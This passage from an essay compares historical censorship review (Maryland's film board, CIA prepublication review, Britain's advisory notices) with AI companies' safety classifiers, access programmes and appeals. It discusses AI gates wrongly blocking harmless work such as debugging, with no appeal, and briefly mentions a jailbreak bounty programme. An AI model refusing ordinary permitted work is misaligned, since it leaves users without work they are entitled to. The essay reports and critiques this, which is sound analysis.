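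The deadlines turned out to be softer than they looked. The Supreme Court of Maryland's *Hewitt v. Maryland State Board of Censors* (1969) concerned two films whose hearing took place on the seventh day instead of by the fifth. The exhibitor argued that this left him free to show them. The judges disagreed, because the trial court had ruled the same day and so had still finished within the seven days it had in total. They left open what would happen if the board itself missed a deadline. (Much longer delays did matter. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days before a case even reached a judge.)

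Star, who owned coin-operated film machines, complained that the board didn't have to explain its refusals. The federal judges replied that the board had to prove its case in court, where the exhibitor would hear the reasons. The duty to sue therefore partly substituted for a duty to explain. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1974.

### What happened to the boards

Four states were still actively censoring films when the Court ruled. The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that all except Maryland stopped within two years. The timing suggests that the ruling led them to stop, but the Court was also narrowing the definition of obscenity in those years, which left censors with less to ban. Maryland continued, which suggests that a state could meet the new conditions if it wanted to.

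The effect of the ruling is hard to see in the boards' own figures. The early Maryland row comes from the Maryland State Archives' *Maryland Manual, 1922* (1922) and the Virginia row from the Zinn Education Project. The 1980 figures come from a *New York Times* report on the board's last meeting, which the Delmar Historical and Art Society (2018) reprinted.

| Board | Films reviewed | Rejected | Share rejected |
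|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, one year in the early 1920s | 5,335 | 57 | 1.1% |
| Virginia, 1922–66 | Over 52,000 | 157 | 0.3% |
| Maryland, 1980 | About 500 | 6 | 1.2% |

Maryland's board rejected almost the same share of films in 1980 as it had six decades earlier, but in the 1920s it had demanded cuts in another 22%. By 1980 obscenity was the only lawful ground for a ban, and the films had changed too.

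The 1980 figure also leaves out the films that nobody submitted. Distributors had shown about 600 X-rated titles in nearby Washington, which had no censor, but never sent them to Maryland. If the board had reviewed and rejected all of them, its rejection rate would have been about 55%. A fast and fair hearing doesn't help people who never apply. The board also didn't keep pornography out of the state, since unlicensed films were on sale on a street the censors could see from their office.

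The board expired in 1981 under a state law that required agencies to justify their existence or shut down. It cost nearly $100,000 a year and collected about $12,000 in fees, and the state senate voted 25 to 20 against reviving it. Courts had made the censors quicker and more careful, but only legislators considered whether the state still needed them.

### Former intelligence officers

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, also published something without permission that was harmless, at least by the government's own account. He didn't send *Decent Interval*, his 1977 book about the fall of Saigon, to the agency for review, but the government didn't argue that it contained classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court, without hearing oral argument, still let the government take all his profits from the book. The main difference from Freedman was that Snepp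 had signed an agreement to submit his writing.

An appeals court had already decided in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972) that the CIA should answer such authors within 30 days. But the court left it to the author to sue, an arrangement the Supreme Court had rejected for films. The workload then grew from roughly 1,000 pages a year in the 1970s to about 150,000 in 2014.

Five former officials challenged the whole system in 2019. One of them, the former CIA analyst Melvin Goodman, had waited 11 months for a decision on a book. Another, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had waited about eight months and then received 113 redactions, many covering information he said was already public. A federal appeals court ruled against them in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). It relied on *Snepp* and the agreements they had signed, and found the review systems reasonable. In 2022 the Supreme Court declined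 to hear the case.

These authors know real secrets, they accepted review as a condition of access, and a mistaken release could permanently expose a person or a method. These are serious reasons to treat them differently from other authors and review their work, but much weaker reasons for long delays or for cutting what newspapers have already printed. An author can appeal within the agency and then sue, but a publisher's deadline may pass first, so many authors presumably accept cuts they think are wrong.

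### Advice that editors can refuse

Britain's system for reviewing sensitive news has almost no legal force. The Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee, which brings together officials and senior journalists, publishes five standing notices on subjects such as military operations, weapons and intelligence work. An editor with a story on one of these subjects can ask the committee's secretary for advice and is free to ignore it. The government can still seek an injunction or prosecute under the Official Secrets Act, even if the editor follows the advice.

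This arrangement shifts the burden entirely to the government, which must go to court to stop a story. Officials also gain nothing by delaying, because if they take three weeks to reply, the story will probably already be in print.

Nobody seems to have published an independent measure of how often editors comply, and individual cases are mixed. In 1967 Prime Minister Harold Wilson accused the *Daily Express* of breaching the notices by reporting that the government routinely inspected overseas telegrams. An inquiry led by Lord Radcliffe cleared the newspaper, but the government rejected its findings. In 2013 *The Guardian* published its first stories from the Snowden documents without asking for advice, but it consulted the secretary about later ones.

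Critics think the system leads editors to withhold too much, because journalists who sit on a committee with officials may come to share the officials' view of what readers should know. The advice is confidential, so readers can't tell what an editor left out because of it. Defenders answer that editors get expert help deciding whether to publish a name or a location, and can still publish the rest of the story.

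The system also depends on there being fairly few editors, whom officials can identify and, if necessary, take to court. An AI company could copy the system by replacing some blocks with warnings. That might be sensible for low-risk questions, but an anonymous user who wants a weapon has no reputation to protect and would click through the warning.

### Appeals, access and bug reports at AI companies

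Anthropic is unusually open about its intended rules. Its four-category list for Claude Fable 5, for example, classes debugging and patching as benign use, and Anthropic says any blocks there are likely to be false positives. A programmer whose debugging is blocked can therefore point to a published standard that the gate has failed to meet. The list is less useful to someone scanning public servers. Low-risk requests like theirs may or may not be allowed, so they can't use the list to show that a particular block was wrong.

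The company invites comments on its safeguards by email and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks for review. This is a good check on false negatives, since outsiders look for them and have somewhere to report them. There is no equivalent programme for harmless requests that the gate blocks, although these are much easier to find.

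People who apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards depend on the company's judgment. Anthropic publishes general grounds for refusing an organisation, including the nature of the organisation's work and whether Anthropic can confirm its identity. The company aims to decide within a set time, but nothing happens if it is late. Its help page describes no appeal against a refusal or a loss of access. The programme generally requires customers to let Anthropic staff review automatic safety flags. Those reviews might reveal mistaken blocks, but Anthropic says their purpose is to catch misuse.

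OpenAI is more explicit about the lack of recourse. The help page for Daybreak, its programme for verified security workers, says that applicants can't retry verification or appeal the result. Support staff can't override or explain a result.

This became a practical problem when security researchers lost access to Blue, the programme's defensive tier. OpenAI confirms the removals. It says it found a technical fault in its verification process and removed the affected individual accounts, and it apologises for "our error". It doesn't give the number of accounts or the date, but the removals probably happened in August 2026, because the tier was announced that month and the page treats September 1 as a coming deadline.

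Affected users could follow an emailed link to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting their access back. They could reply to the email if the process failed. The researchers therefore had to prove their eligibility a second time because of OpenAI's mistake. The company may have had good reason to act quickly, since a fault in verification could have let in attackers. That would justify suspending accounts while somebody checks them, but not denying rejected researchers an appeal.

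OpenAI offers more help with a single blocked request than with a loss of access. If clearly defensive work is blocked, an approved user can send support the request's ID and a description of the task. Users who lose access seem to need help more, because that can stop a researcher's work altogether, while a blocked request often delays it by a few minutes.

### When a government asks for the filter

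The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, as the Supreme Court restated in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). A user whom Claude refuses therefore can't demand that Anthropic go to a judge, meet a deadline or prove its case, as Freedman could demand of Maryland. The question is harder if the company is refusing because officials asked it to.

Officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles. The commission had no power to ban anything, but its notices mentioned prosecution and police officers followed up on them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously applied the same principle to a New York regulator who allegedly pressed insurers to drop a gun-rights group.

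It is hard to say which side of this line the events of June 2026 fall on. Two weeks after a government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). OpenAI did this at the government's request. An executive order issued earlier that month had set up government vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described participation as voluntary.

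On one view, OpenAI made its own decision. It had commercial and safety reasons to cooperate, it called the restriction temporary, and it was free to object in public that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". If a company would have adopted a filter anyway, talking with officials doesn't make the filter government censorship.

The opposing argument is that a request is harder to refuse when the government has just forced a competitor's product offline. A company that expects to need official goodwill for its next model may agree to almost anything. The public then gets the restriction without the safeguards of a law. O'Brien quotes Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, as saying that almost nobody in his industry thought the action against Anthropic had a factual basis. A procedure like Freedman's would have required the government to show a judge that basis within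 days.

These were limits on who could use a model, not rulings on particular answers, so the film and book cases fit them imperfectly. A filter on answers about codebreaking would be more like those cases, but a user would still struggle to challenge it in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Court turned away people who said officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts, because they couldn't link the harm they feared to the government. A user blocked by a classifier would have even more trouble proving that link, since the company wrote the rules and trained the classifier in private. The company could sue much more easily, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with the officials who review its models.

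### Which checks could work at AI scale

The systems differ most in who has to act when the reviewer is wrong.

| | Maryland's film board after 1965 | CIA review | British notices | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 15 days to a court ruling | Weeks or months | Editors needn't wait | Seconds for an answer, days or weeks for verified access |
| Who has to act to change the result | The board, in order to ban | The author | The government, in order to stop a story | The user |
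| Who has the last word | A judge | The agency, or a judge if the author sues | The editor, or a judge if the government sues | The company |
| What outsiders can see | The law and court rulings | The general rules | The notices, but not the advice | General rules, but few individual decisions |

Holding a hearing for every refusal would be impractical. In the earlier example, a chatbot had ten million exchanges a day and the gate refused 5,000 of them. Spending an hour on each would take 625 people working eight-hour days, and most users would have reworded the question or left long before their hearing. Reviewing only the refusals that users contest would take much less work. If one refused user in 100 asked for a review, and each review took 20 minutes, the company would need about 17 hours of work a day, or two or three people. Attackers would appeal too, so reviewers couldn't release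 an answer just because a user argued persuasively for it.

Decisions about accounts are rarer and matter more, so somebody who didn't make the first decision could realistically review each one. A time limit would also be easy to adopt, but Hewitt's case shows that missing it needs to have a consequence. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be reckless for an applicant who wants help writing exploits. But a company that suspends a researcher it has already approved could be required to restore access after a fixed number of days unless it finds a specific reason not to.

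Software can easily give reasons for its decisions, because the classifier already has a category. Security limits how specific those reasons can be. A defender who sees "Blocked as exploit development" knows what to apply for, but disclosing the exact phrase that raised the score would help an attacker work out what to change. Most reasons for rejecting an identity check are less sensitive, and an applicant with an expired document could fix the problem if told about it.

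Sampled audits are better suited to AI gates than to older ones, because the company may already have the decisions in a searchable form. At ten minutes a case, outside specialists could check 1,000 blocks in about 170 hours, but they would have to sample each subject separately. If virology makes up 2% of blocks, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 virology cases. If half of those blocks were wrong, the estimated error rate would have a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points. With 400 virology cases, the margin would fall to about 5.

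The auditors also have to choose the cases themselves and use a standard that the company didn't write. The archives audit didn't fully meet the second requirement, because it mostly judged agencies by their own guides. Auditors would avoid this by labelling each block for uplift as well as for the company's rule, as in a test for drift.
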